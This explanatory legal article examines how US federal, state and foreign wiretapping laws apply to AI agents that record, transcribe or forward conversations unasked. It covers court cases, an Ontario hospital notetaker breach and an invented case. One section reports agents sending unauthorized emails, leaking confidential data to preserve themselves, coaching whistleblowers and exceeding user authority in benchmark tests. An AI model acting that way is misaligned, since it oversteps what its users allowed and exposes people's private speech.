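# Wiretapping and eavesdropping law applied to autonomous AI agents

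## What wiretapping laws cover and what AI agents do with conversations

Wiretapping and eavesdropping laws forbid people to use a device to listen in on, or record, a private conversation without permission. In the United States, the main federal statute is the Wiretap Act of 1968. States also have their own statutes, and the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) is stricter than the federal one. Legislators wrote these laws with a person in mind, one with a tap on a telephone line or a microphone in a wall. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as joining calls or sending email, without a person ordering each one. It can record, transcribe or forward a conversation when nobody told it to. Neither statute has a rule made for such software, so courts have to work from definitions written for telephones, tape recorders and email.

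### Why Congress and California acted

English common law treated people as a public nuisance if they listened under walls, windows or eaves and then spread tales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), American states extended the idea to telegraph and telephone wires. Federal law lagged behind, and in *Olmstead* (1928) the Supreme Court upheld a Seattle bootlegger's conviction on wiretap evidence because the government had not physically entered his property. Congress responded in 1934 by banning the interception and divulging of wire messages, but the ban did not cover machines that record face-to-face conversations. The Court changed course in 1967, when *Katz* extended constitutional protection to a bookmaker's calls from a public phone booth and *Berger* struck down New York's system of eavesdropping warrants for its lack of limits.

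The Wiretap Act, passed a year later, outlawed wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping in general but let police do both under a court order. In its findings, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions*, Congress complained of "extensive wiretapping carried on without legal sanctions" and of private parties who used the results as evidence in court. The central prohibition applies to any person who intentionally intercepts a communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. Other clauses forbid people to disclose or use contents that they know, or have reason to know, came from an unlawful interception. The Act does not cover someone who listens at a door without a device, or someone who captures a conversation by accident, since "inadvertent conduct is no crime", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act's definition of "person" lists individuals,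 companies, other organizations and government employees, but not machines.

California's legislature had acted first, passing CIPA in 1967. It declared that new eavesdropping devices had created "a serious threat to the free exercise of personal liberties", a finding restated in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 249* (2013). Two sections matter most here. Section 631 covers tapping a line, and also reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent. Section 632 covers using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation.

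*Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a divorce case, shows that the legislature was worried about hidden listeners. A woman telephoned her former husband from Joan Clark's place of business and asked Clark to listen on an extension. Clark later testified about what she had heard, and the husband sued her. The California Supreme Court held that this kind of listening could violate section 631 even though one of the two speakers had invited it. The court reasoned that anyone who confides in another person risks having that person repeat it, but that this is different from having a hidden second listener on the line at the time, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". That phrase comes close to describing software that one participant lets into a call.

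### Wire, oral and electronic communications

The Wiretap Act of 1968 protected only speech, whether by telephone or in person. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended the Wiretap Act to data such as email. The 1986 law also created the Stored Communications Act, a separate law on access to stored messages, and set rules for devices that log the numbers a telephone dials. Before 1986, "intercept" meant to acquire something by ear. Congress added the words "or other" to the definition so that copying text could count too. It also narrowed "contents" to the substance or meaning of a communication, removing the identity of the parties and the fact that they communicated. A transcript of a meeting therefore counts as contents, but a log showing only that two people met does not.

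Federal law now sorts communications into three kinds, under definitions in the U.S. Code:

- A wire communication carries the human voice at some point and travels at least partly by wire, cable or a similar connection. A telephone call is the standard example.
- An oral communication is speech in person, by someone who expects that nobody is intercepting it and has good reason to expect so.
- An electronic communication is almost any other transfer of writing, images, sounds or data by wire, radio or similar means. Email and text messages belong here.

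One online meeting can involve all three kinds of communication. Read literally, the definitions make the participants' voices wire communications and the typed chat electronic. If a laptop's microphone also picks up two colleagues talking across the room, their talk is probably oral. The label matters because only the definition of oral communications depends on what the speaker could reasonably expect. Once a message is stored on a server, the Stored Communications Act usually applies instead. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that this separate law governs unlawful access to stored communications.

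### One-party and all-party consent

Under the federal rule of one-party consent, a private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or if any participant has agreed beforehand, even if the others don't know. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* adds that consent may be express or implied, and that recording is not allowed if its purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

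California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential communication "without the consent of all parties". If one of two people on a telephone call secretly records it, the recording is lawful under the federal rule because the person recording has consented, but unlawful under the California rule if the conversation was confidential, because the other person has not. The two approaches conflict when a call crosses a state line, as in the California Supreme Court's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*, where a brokerage's Atlanta employees had recorded calls with clients in California.

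In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the participants may repeat it to others later. A woman had used a voice-activated recorder to tape her husband's telephone calls with his adult son, some of which only set the time and place of a meeting. Lower courts had disagreed about whether the son had to show that he expected the content to stay private, and the court held that he did not. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*, section 632.7 extended all-party consent in 1992 to calls that involve a cellular or cordless telephone, whether or not they are confidential.

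Both rules assume that somebody decided to record and could have asked first. With an AI agent that assumption often fails.

### How an agent comes to record or forward unasked

People have begun to give agents access to the accounts that carry their conversations. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes users who let agents book restaurants, plan trips and organize inboxes full of email and texts. Instructions tend to be loose, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation that goes wrong, points out that a vague request gives the agent considerable authority over how it carries out the task. A user who asks for help with meetings may never consider whether the agent will record them.

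A **false activation** occurs when a voice assistant mistakes other speech for its wake word, such as "Alexa", and starts recording. In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, who gave her name only as Danielle, learned that this had happened in her home. Pullen (2018) recounts in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* that one of her husband's employees in Seattle telephoned and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately. He had received audio files of a conversation inside the couple's house. The couple had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system, according to Day (2018) in *Amazon's Alexa recorded and shared a conversation without consent, report says*.

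According to Amazon's explanation, reproduced in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, an Echo speaker misheard background conversation four times. It woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa", then took the talk that followed for a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched more of the talk to a name in the customer's contact list. It then asked aloud whether that name was right, and took further conversation for "right". Neither question worked as a check, because the software looked for the answers in the same background talk it had already misheard. On Amazon's account, nobody in the house or at Amazon meant to record or send anything, which makes it hard to apply a statute that punishes intentional interception. Smart-speaker owners have since gone to court over false activations.

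With **a default or standing setting**, the software works as designed, but no person had the particular conversation in mind. The best-documented example comes from a hospital in Ontario, Canada. A doctor left the hospital in June 2023, but the organizer of its online hepatology rounds, where physicians discuss liver patients, never took him off the invitation, which went to his personal email address. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a notetaker (an app that joins online meetings and transcribes them), on his own device. On September 23 the notetaker found the rounds in his calendar, joined the meeting and recorded it. It then automatically emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation.

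The hospital found out from that email. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) reports that the transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients, and that the recipient list had 65 people on it. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made the request itself, and recommended using a virtual lobby where the host manually approves each participant.

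Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor's AI agent attended the rounds without him, which is the observation that matters most for wiretapping law. The commissioner's office handled the matter under Ontario's health privacy statute, so it did not need to consider whether anyone had intercepted the conversation, but an American court would. Even one-party consent requires a participant to have consented, and the only person who had switched on the notetaker was not in the meeting.

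An agent with standing connections to a user's accounts can send a message to the wrong place even when the user has expressly told it where to report. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections.

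An agent may also send information, or start a recording, because doing so advances the task it is pursuing. The evidence for sending is recent and comes mostly from tests. In February 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorization. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes the behavior of Cass, an autonomous agent in an experiment by the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents in simulated settings, includes cases of models coaching whistleblowers. Lynch told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that in one of these cases Claude had not been instructed to leak or to coach a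 person into leaking, and asked who was accountable for what it did. A critic in the same article objected that researchers can arrange such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. That is a fair caution about how often this happens in ordinary use, but the tests still show that it is possible.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed the authority a user gave them. In its tests, agents did so in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved, and in 17.6% under malicious injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), although this association does not prove that asking was the cause. None of this evidence concerns an agent that secretly recorded a live call to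 get a job done. It is an inference from how readily agents send things that one would do so, and a modest inference if the agent is already in the meeting with a transcription tool.

### An invented case: Ana's thirty calls

In a hypothetical case, Ana, a consultant in Texas, lets an assistant agent manage her meetings. She is its deployer, the person who puts it to work, not the developer that built it. She gives it her calendar and email account and never mentions recording.

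In one month the agent joins and transcribes 30 calls with clients, including 25 different clients in California and one in Germany. Ana leaves one of the calls early. Without instructions from her, the agent stays and keeps transcribing while the others talk, then emails the transcript to everyone on the invitation and sends a passage from it to a regulator.

Her month combines the Ontario pattern with the goal-directed one. The agent seems to have joined and transcribed because of a standing setting, and to have messaged the regulator to serve some purpose of its task. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a paper on software that reports wrongdoing, identifies liability for wrongful reports as an unresolved legal question.

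The clients' speech on the calls is wire communication, and the email that carried the transcript is electronic communication. Under the federal rule, Ana's consent would be enough for the calls she took part in, if letting an agent manage her meetings amounts to consent to record them. For the minutes after she left, someone still on the line would need to have consented. Under the California rule, her consent alone would never be enough, and the agent did not ask any of the 25 Californians for theirs.

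## Which state's or country's law applies

Federal and California law gave different results for Ana's calls, so a court has to know which law governs before it can decide much else. Federal law applies across the United States, but it sets only a minimum. In *Kearney*, the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney argued that the Wiretap Act displaced California's stricter rule. The California Supreme Court disagreed, citing a legislative committee report from the time of the Act, according to which states could pass stricter laws, or none at all, but not looser ones. A recording that is legal under federal law can therefore still be a crime under state law, and a permissive state law is no defense to a federal charge.

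### The all-party states

Every state except Vermont has at least one law about recording or eavesdropping on private conversations, according to the Reporters Committee's *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*, a legal guide for journalists. The guide lists 11 states that mainly require everyone's consent and six more that require it only for some conversations.

| Whose consent the state requires | States |
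|---|---|
| Everyone's, for most recordings | California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan (at least when an outsider records), Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Washington |
| Everyone's in person, one party's by phone | Missouri, Oregon |
| Everyone's by phone, one party's in person | Connecticut, Nevada |
| Everyone's in particularly private places, one party's elsewhere | Hawaii, Maine |

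The remaining states with recording laws accept one party's consent, and in Vermont only the federal rule applies.

Such lists differ slightly in which states they include. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026), an article by two practicing lawyers, names nine all-party states and leaves out Delaware and Michigan. Michigan's status is uncertain because its rule may not apply to people who record their own conversations. The lists also go out of date. An older guide, the Digital Media Law Project's *Recording Phone Calls, Conversations, Meetings and Hearings*, notes that the Illinois statute was struck down as unconstitutional in 2014, but the legislature soon passed a replacement, and Illinois is back on both current lists.

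Even where the lists agree that a state is "all-party", the rules differ. Massachusetts bans secret recording but does not require explicit consent, according to the Digital Media Law Project, so a recorder that everyone knows about may be lawful there even if nobody has agreed to it. California's section 632 covers only confidential conversations, so one party's consent is enough to record a conversation in a public place where no one would expect confidentiality, according to Oxford University Press' *States That Require Consent of All Parties for Taping*. To judge whether people could reasonably expect privacy, courts tend to look at where they were, what they were discussing and how loudly they were talking. The Reporters Committee warns that the outcome is hard to predict. Software that starts recording by itself would have to make the same judgment, often from an audio feed alone.

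Separate consent rules for phone calls and in-person conversations are hard to apply to an agent on a laptop, which may record both in the same transcript. Suppose a manager in Portland, Oregon, joins a video meeting while a colleague sits beside her, and her agent transcribes everything the microphone picks up. If a court treats the meeting as a phone call, her consent covers what the remote participants say, but Oregon also requires the colleague's consent for the conversation between the two of them in the room. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a video meeting as a phone call, since many of these statutes are decades old.

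Wearable recorders raise questions about in-person recording rules more often, because they pick up strangers' speech. *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) describes two features in test versions of Apple's software. One transcribes the last 15 seconds of nearby speech when the wearer double-presses a button. The other listens through the day and writes summaries, and in Cox's tests it captured café conversations that he had no part in. New Hampshire's Department of Justice told Cox that it was reviewing the technology and had contacted Apple. New Hampshire requires all parties to consent to recording, and a wearer who drives across its border with Vermont while the feature is running comes under a different recording law.

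### Washington's two rules

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.73.030 Intercepting, recording, or divulging private communication* contains two separate prohibitions. Paragraph (a) covers a private communication sent "by telephone, telegraph, radio, or other device" between two or more individuals, whether the points it travels between are inside or outside the state. Paragraph (b) covers a private conversation and does not require any transmission. Both require the person recording to first get the consent of everyone taking part.

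Paragraph (a) covers an online meeting, because the participants' words reach each other through a device, while paragraph (b) covers talk around a kitchen table. In *Garner v. Amazon*, a class action about Alexa devices, the judge ruled that only paragraph (b) could apply to speech that a device had recorded by mistake inside a home. An agent in a meeting room could fall under both paragraphs, for the same reason as the laptop in Portland.

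Both paragraphs apply to a recording device "regardless how" it "is powered or actuated". Read literally, this means it doesn't matter whether somebody pressed a button, a sound tripped a switch or an agent started the recording itself. The section also omits the word "intentionally", which appears in both the Wiretap Act and California's section 632. Of the recording laws discussed here, Washington's wording therefore most easily covers a machine acting unasked. It doesn't settle who has broken the law, because the prohibition binds individuals, companies, associations and government bodies, and a device is none of these.

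The statute makes consent fairly easy to obtain. One party only has to announce to all the others, in any reasonably effective way, that a recording is about to begin, and the recording must include the announcement. One party's consent is enough for some calls, including those that report an emergency, convey threats of extortion or bodily harm, or come repeatedly or at an extremely inconvenient hour. A person who receives a threat can usually tell that the exception applies. But an agent that was already recording when the threat came would have broken the rule by recording the earlier part of the call, unless it had everyone's consent.

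### When participants are in different states

Several states' laws can apply to one call. In *Kearney*, the California Supreme Court gave the example of someone in a third state tapping a call between Georgia and California without either speaker's knowledge. The tap violates the law of both speakers' states, and each state has a real interest in enforcing its own law. When the laws conflict, the court hearing the case chooses between them using its own state's method, so the outcome can depend on where someone sues.

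*Kearney* is the leading decision on recorded calls. Two Californians with accounts at Salomon's Atlanta office held stock options that they could exercise only through the firm. They later brought claims against Salomon over its advice, and apparently discovered during that dispute that the office had been taping clients' calls. Georgia law allows a participant to record a call. The lower courts rejected the Californians' suit over the taping, and the Court of Appeal worried that any other result would "bless a legalistic 'gotcha'" against firms that followed their own state's law.

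California courts handle such conflicts in three steps. They check whether the laws differ, then whether each state has a genuine interest in applying its law to the facts. If both do, the court applies the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied, regardless of which law is better policy.

The laws differed. The plaintiffs argued that Georgia had no interest in the case because nobody had invaded a Georgian's privacy. The court answered that Georgia's law also governs what people in Georgia may do, and that the state had a legitimate interest in protecting those who relied on that law. Salomon argued that California was regulating conduct in Atlanta. The court replied that a person who secretly records a Californian from another state acts within California, much as a person who shoots at someone across a state line acts in the state where the target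 is.

Finally, the court compared the harm each state would suffer if the other's law applied, and it chose California law because California's harm would be much greater. Many firms that serve Californians have offices or call centers elsewhere. If they could all record in secret, California's protection would be much weaker, and local firms that obeyed the law would be at a disadvantage. Georgia would lose little, because its law doesn't require anyone to record in secret. A firm in Atlanta could keep recording every call as long as it told its California clients at the start.

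Because earlier decisions were inconsistent, the court refused damages for Salomon's past recordings and allowed the plaintiffs to seek only an order against future ones. Out-of-state businesses have been on notice since 2006 that they face the full range of civil penalties. The court left two situations undecided: an individual in another state recording an isolated personal call, and a business recording a call because it has specific grounds to suspect the caller of wrongdoing.

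The earlier decisions matter because other states are free to follow them. In 1998 a Florida appeals court applied Florida's all-party rule to a call recorded in Georgia. Federal courts in Massachusetts instead applied the law of the place where the recording was made, even though the people complaining were Massachusetts residents. In *Becker v. Computer Sciences Corp.* (1982), a federal court in Texas applied Texas law to calls that an employee in Texas had recorded with coworkers in California. Bloomberg Government reports that the place of interception still controls in many states, and that some courts avoid the conflict between state laws by treating the issue as a question about evidence.

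The most recent ruling is in *Garner*, a case about AI software. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) dealt with people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else in the household had registered. Amazon wanted Washington law to govern all their state claims, but Judge Robert Lasnik refused. He held that, where the parties have no contract, the most significant place is where the secret recording and the resulting injury happened, and that the law of the injured person's home state should govern. He applied Florida law to the Florida plaintiff and Maryland law to the Maryland plaintiff.

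Florida, Maryland and Washington all require all-party consent, but the judge found that their laws conflicted. Amazon had relied on Washington precedent about implied consent, and the judge saw no sign that Florida's courts followed it. A company therefore can't prepare a single defense for all the all-party states.

The ruling also depended on the absence of a contract. Customers who had registered a device themselves had accepted terms that selected Washington law, and the court had held them to it. A similar distinction is likely with meeting software. The terms an account holder accepts may settle which law governs that person's dispute with the vendor (the company that runs the recording service), but the other people on the call have not accepted any terms.

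*Garner* is of limited help with remote meetings because the plaintiffs lived, spoke and were recorded in the same house, so the judge did not have to decide which location mattered most. On a call between Texas and California, the recording may happen in one state and the injury in another. *Kearney* addresses that problem by placing the injury where the speaker is. However, its reasoning concerns "California residents while they are in California", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a Californian who joins a call while visiting Nevada.

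### Why an agent may not know where people are

The court in *Kearney* thought a firm could easily identify calls involving California because it knows which clients live there, can use caller ID for incoming calls, and can have employees ask. That was reasonable for a brokerage with customer files and an employee on every call, but an agent that joins a meeting from a calendar entry may have only a list of email addresses. An area code shows where someone got a phone number, perhaps years ago, and an internet address may belong to a company network in another state. People also join from trains and airports, and a late arrival can make another state's law apply to a meeting already under way.

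The agent's location is just as hard to determine. The Reporters Committee notes that some courts apply the law of the place where the recording device is. That place is obvious for a tape recorder, but a cloud-based agent may capture audio in one data center and store it in another, and its deployer may not know where either one is. The rule could then apply the law of a state with no connection to anyone on the call. That seems a good reason for courts to prefer the speaker's location, although it is harder for the agent to discover.

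The usual advice is to follow the strictest law that might apply instead of trying to work out which one does. The Reporters Committee recommends this for interstate calls. Bloomberg Government gives similar advice for AI notetakers, and suggests notice in the calendar invitation, an on-screen banner and a roll call for consent, with a procedure for people who join late or object. *Kearney* indirectly supports this approach. The court thought the burden on Georgia was small because a short announcement would satisfy California law.

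Having an agent always follow the strictest law has drawbacks. People speak less freely when they know they are being recorded. Someone in a one-party state may also have a good reason to record in secret, such as documenting harassment, and an agent that always announced itself would be useless for that. There is also no single strictest standard. Washington requires the announcement to be on the recording itself, and an announcement that satisfies Washington may not be enough in Germany. These objections carry little weight for a meeting assistant, because its users rarely need secrecy, and a person who does can start a recording deliberately and take responsibility for it.

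More seriously, the advice assumes that a device can detect when it is recording and can speak to everyone in range. A smart speaker that has misheard its wake word can't detect this, and a watch in a café can't speak to everyone nearby. For devices like these, the strictest rule is in practice a reason not to record at all.

### Outside the United States

Foreign statutes differ on whose consent counts. The criminal laws described below all depend on what a person intended or knew, so they fit less well than Washington's statute when an agent acts without being asked.

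Section 201 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998) makes it an offense to record another person's privately spoken words without authority, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine. It has no exception for participants in the conversation, so in practice everyone recorded must consent. The same penalty applies to using such a recording or giving it to someone else. A separate clause covers using a listening device to intercept private words not meant for the person using it.

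Under section 15 of the Code, only intentional conduct is punishable unless a provision expressly covers negligence, and section 201 does not. A deployer who doesn't know that her agent has started recording lacks intention, so she would have a good defense to the charge of making the recording. The defense would weaken once she found the first unexpected transcript, because German courts also treat people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result and accept it. If she then forwarded the audio, she would be doing so knowingly.

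It is less clear whether section 201 covers software that turns speech into text and keeps no sound, since the main offense requires an audio recording. Schmidt's *AI Transcription of Meetings* discusses whether every participant has to consent explicitly and which technical settings might make active consent unnecessary. *Kurzpapier 4 Gespraechstranskription* (2026), from the German data protection association GDD, stresses that companies have to satisfy both the Criminal Code and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It describes consent as one of the most important GDPR grounds in practice. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), however, Bavaria's data protection regulator considers that employees often cannot give valid consent, so an employer may need to show a legitimate interest and explain why the transcription is necessary. An employer could thus have a valid ground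 under the GDPR and still need each speaker's authority under the Criminal Code.

German law has limited reach over recordings made abroad. Under section 9 of the Code, an offense takes place where the offender acted, or where its result occurred if the result is an element of the offense. For a recording made in Texas, a prosecutor would have to argue that the result occurred in Germany, where the speaker was. This is close to the reasoning in *Kearney*. Section 7 can also apply if the victim is a German national, but generally only if the act is a crime where it happened, so Texas's one-party consent rule could prevent its use.

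**The European Union.** Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit "persons other than users" from listening to, tapping or storing communications on public networks and services without the consent of the users concerned. The directive defines a user as a natural person. A participant who records her own call is a user, so the directive leaves her recording to national laws such as section 201. Her agent cannot be a user, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's recording counts as hers, which is difficult to argue once she has left the call. Article 5(1) does not require intention, but it binds member states, and each country's implementing law determines when a person is liable.

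The European Commission has given up on a 2017 proposal to replace the directive with a regulation. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend EU rules on data protection, AI and cybersecurity together. As proposed, the omnibus would change the directive's rules on cookies and other access to people's devices (Article 5(3)) but not its ban on listening (Article 5(1)). The data protection authority of the German state of Saxony welcomed targeted changes to the GDPR but warned against weakening fundamental rights.

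In the United Kingdom, section 3 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offense to intentionally intercept a communication in the course of its transmission without lawful authority. Interception means making the content available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient, either at the time or later through a recording. Outside official surveillance, consent provides lawful authority only if both the sender and the intended recipient give it. A participant who records a call for her own use does not intercept it, because no one else receives the content.

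An agent may make the content available to an outsider if it passes the audio to a vendor whose staff can listen. The offense still requires that a person intended the interception and that it took place in the UK. An agent that an American deployer runs on American servers may therefore fall outside the Act even when the other speaker is in London. The Act does not cover in-person conversations.

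**Canada.** Section 184 of Canada's Criminal Code forbids knowingly intercepting a private communication with a device, and recording counts as interception. Consent from either the speaker or the intended listener is a defense. Canada is therefore a one-party consent country, and under section 183.1 one speaker's or intended listener's consent is enough even for a group conversation. The law covers cross-border calls if the speaker is in Canada or intends the call to reach someone there. A person who didn't know that an agent was recording has not "knowingly" intercepted anything. A deployer who knew can rely on her own consent, but only for words that someone intended her to hear.

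**New South Wales.** Australian states have their own surveillance statutes alongside a federal law on intercepting calls in transit. In New South Wales, the Surveillance Devices Act 2007 forbids a person to knowingly use a listening device, or cause someone else to use one, to record a private conversation, even if that person is taking part in it. A participant may record if all the principal parties (the people who speak or are spoken to) consent. One principal party's consent is enough if the recording is reasonably necessary to protect that party's lawful interests, or if it is not made for the purpose of sharing the conversation with outsiders.

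Section 7 also exempts the unintentional hearing of a private conversation through a listening device. This would help a deployer who overheard something through a device that had switched itself on, but it is weaker protection for someone whose agent kept a transcript, because it refers to hearing and not recording. The exception for recordings that stay among the participants is harder to apply because it depends on the purpose of the recording, and when an agent has started one unasked, there may be no human purpose to examine.

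### Which laws reach Ana's calls

If Ana's California clients sue at home, *Kearney* gives them a strong argument that California law covers every call they took from California. These were business calls, and *Kearney* is two decades old, so she can't plead that the law was uncertain. She could argue that a California court has no jurisdiction over a lone consultant in Texas. That argument is stronger for her than for the brokerage in *Kearney*, which had offices across California, but her 25 clients there still make it difficult. If the dispute reached a Texas court, she could cite *Becker* and ask for Texas's one-party rule. However, *Becker* involved colleagues at the same company, and clients have a better claim to the protection of their own state. Section 201 could apply to the German client's call, but a prosecutor would have to show both that the offense took place in Germany and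 that Ana meant to record. She had never mentioned recording to her agent, but if she saw transcripts during the month and did nothing, it would be harder to argue that she didn't intend to record the later calls.

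## Whether a machine's capture of speech counts as interception

Whichever law governs, a client who sues over a recording has to show that the software did something the statute forbids. Under the Wiretap Act, that means an interception, which the U.S. Code defines as "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through "any electronic, mechanical, or other device". Most courts also require the acquisition to happen while the communication is under way. California's section 631 has its own timing rule, and several lawsuits over website chats and tracking failed under that rule in 2025 and 2026.

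### Device, acquisition and contents

A device is any apparatus "which can be used to intercept" a communication. The definition is circular, but it is broad enough to cover a laptop with a microphone or a server that runs a notetaker. The computer that runs an agent is an apparatus, though a defendant could object that the agent itself is only a program.

The Act exempts hearing aids and similar devices that correct a person's hearing to no better than normal. A deaf user might argue that this exemption covers an agent showing live captions. The argument weakens if the agent keeps the captions, since normal hearing doesn't produce a transcript. The Act also exempts some telephone equipment that customers and communications providers use in the ordinary course of business.

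The Act doesn't define "acquisition". *Definition—"Intercept"*, part of an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, limits interception to taking part in "the contemporaneous acquisition of the communication" through a device. It draws this reading from *United States v. Turk*, a 1976 appeals decision. Under this reading, a colleague who only receives a transcript the next day has not intercepted anything, although the Act's separate rules on disclosure and use may still apply. The reading also requires the accused person to have participated in the acquisition, which is hard to show when software started recording by itself.

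Contents include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), the Northern District of California applied the same definition to CIPA. A woman had visited the website of a company that treats eating disorders, and Judge Vince Chhabria held that the addresses of the pages she opened were contents because they revealed that she had researched anorexia and looked at treatment options. By that standard, even a single line in an agent's notes, such as "client is worried about layoffs", is contents.

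### The timing rule in *Konop*

The federal timing rule developed in cases about stored text. Judge Boochever explained it in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (2002) for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Robert Konop, a pilot, ran a password-protected website that criticized his employer and his union. The site's terms barred managers from viewing it. A vice president of the airline got in by using two pilots' names with their permission. By Konop's count, the vice president logged in more than 20 times under one of the names.

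Boochever held that a website is intercepted only if it is "acquired during transmission, not while it is in electronic storage", though he acknowledged that the definition of "intercept", read alone, seems to cover acquiring a message at any time. He relied on the ordinary meaning of the word, which is to stop or seize something before it arrives, and on the Stored Communications Act, which lets police obtain stored messages under easier procedures than a wiretap order. If reading a stored message were an interception, police would need a wiretap order to do what Congress had allowed under the easier procedures.

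The rule now covers telephone calls and voicemail as well as text. From 1986 to 2001, the definition of a wire communication included storage, and in 1998 the Ninth Circuit concluded that a person could intercept a voicemail. Congress removed storage from the definition in 2001, and Boochever took the change as approval of the narrow meaning of "intercept".

Messages also pause in computer memory on their way across the internet, and a strict version of the rule could leave them unprotected at every pause. In *U.S. v. Councilman* (2005), the messages were in memory or on hard disks in a company's system when they were copied. The trial judge reconsidered the charge in light of *Konop*, but the federal appeals court in Boston held that the Wiretap Act covered the copying. Other appeals courts have treated any retrieval from storage, even brief storage, as outside the Act.

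Simple Justice's *A Silly Millisecond Longer* (2008) criticizes a judge's ruling that a defendant had not intercepted emails because copying them had not stopped them from reaching their recipients. It quotes law professor Orin Kerr, who warned that the government could avoid the wiretapping laws by asking an internet provider to copy every email a millisecond after it arrived.

The timing of capture is seldom in doubt when an agent is on a live call, because the agent has to capture the words as people speak them unless someone else is recording. If the agent saves the audio and transcribes it overnight, the interception most likely happened during the call, when the agent acquired the speech.

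An agent that waits for the meeting to end and then downloads the meeting service's recording may produce the same transcript as one that captures the meeting live. But under *Konop* it has taken the material from storage, so the Stored Communications Act is the law to examine. That Act also governs an agent that searches old emails or chat histories. An agent that automatically forwards each email as it arrives is harder to classify.

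### California's requirement that someone read the message in transit

The second clause of CIPA's section 631(a) applies to anyone who reads or tries to read a message in transit, or tries "to learn the contents or meaning" of it, unless everyone involved has agreed. The federal Act requires that someone acquire the message in transit, but several judges have interpreted the California clause to require that someone read it in transit, which is harder to prove against software that copies first and analyzes later.

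The outcome of *Doe* depended on that difference. Eating Recovery Center had installed the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Meta so that a business can target them with advertising. The woman began seeing the center's advertisements on Facebook on the day of her first visit. She argued that Meta had read her communications with the website and that the center had helped.

Her evidence was that Meta filters incoming data to remove information it does not want to store. Chhabria gave two reasons why this was not reading in transit. He thought automatic filtering was more like sorting mail than reading it. The filtering also happened after the message had reached the website, because data went to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it went to the website, and Meta had to reassemble the encrypted pieces before it could filter them.

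She also argued that capturing a message in transit is itself an attempt "to learn" its contents, even if the learning comes later. Chhabria found this plausible but rejected it. Section 632 already deals with recording, and it would be largely redundant online if section 631 covered the same conduct. CIPA is also a criminal statute, and courts resolve ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favor. He ruled this way "albeit without a great deal of confidence" and called the outcome strange, since Meta does effectively the same thing whether it receives the data just before or just after the website does.

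Claims over chat boxes have failed for lack of evidence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.* (2025), a shopper alleged that Salesforce, which helped run the chat on a shoe company's website, had read her messages. She pointed to Salesforce's encryption of each message and to a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The court said this evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce could read the messages, but the clause requires that it read them or tried to. The decision is not binding precedent.

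Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed a similar case against the clothing retailer Beyond Yoga, the legal blog Inside Class Actions reported in February 2026. The retailer's expert showed that the chat software kept messages encrypted from sending until after receipt, so the vendor could not have intercepted their content in transit. The shopper who sued had no admissible evidence to rebut this. Her expert had not signed his declaration under penalty of perjury, and the parts she cited described how the software worked on the vendor's own website.

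Encryption is a much weaker defense for a meeting agent. It keeps out someone who taps the connection, but an agent must have usable audio to transcribe a call. The transcript also proves that the software did more than store an unread copy.

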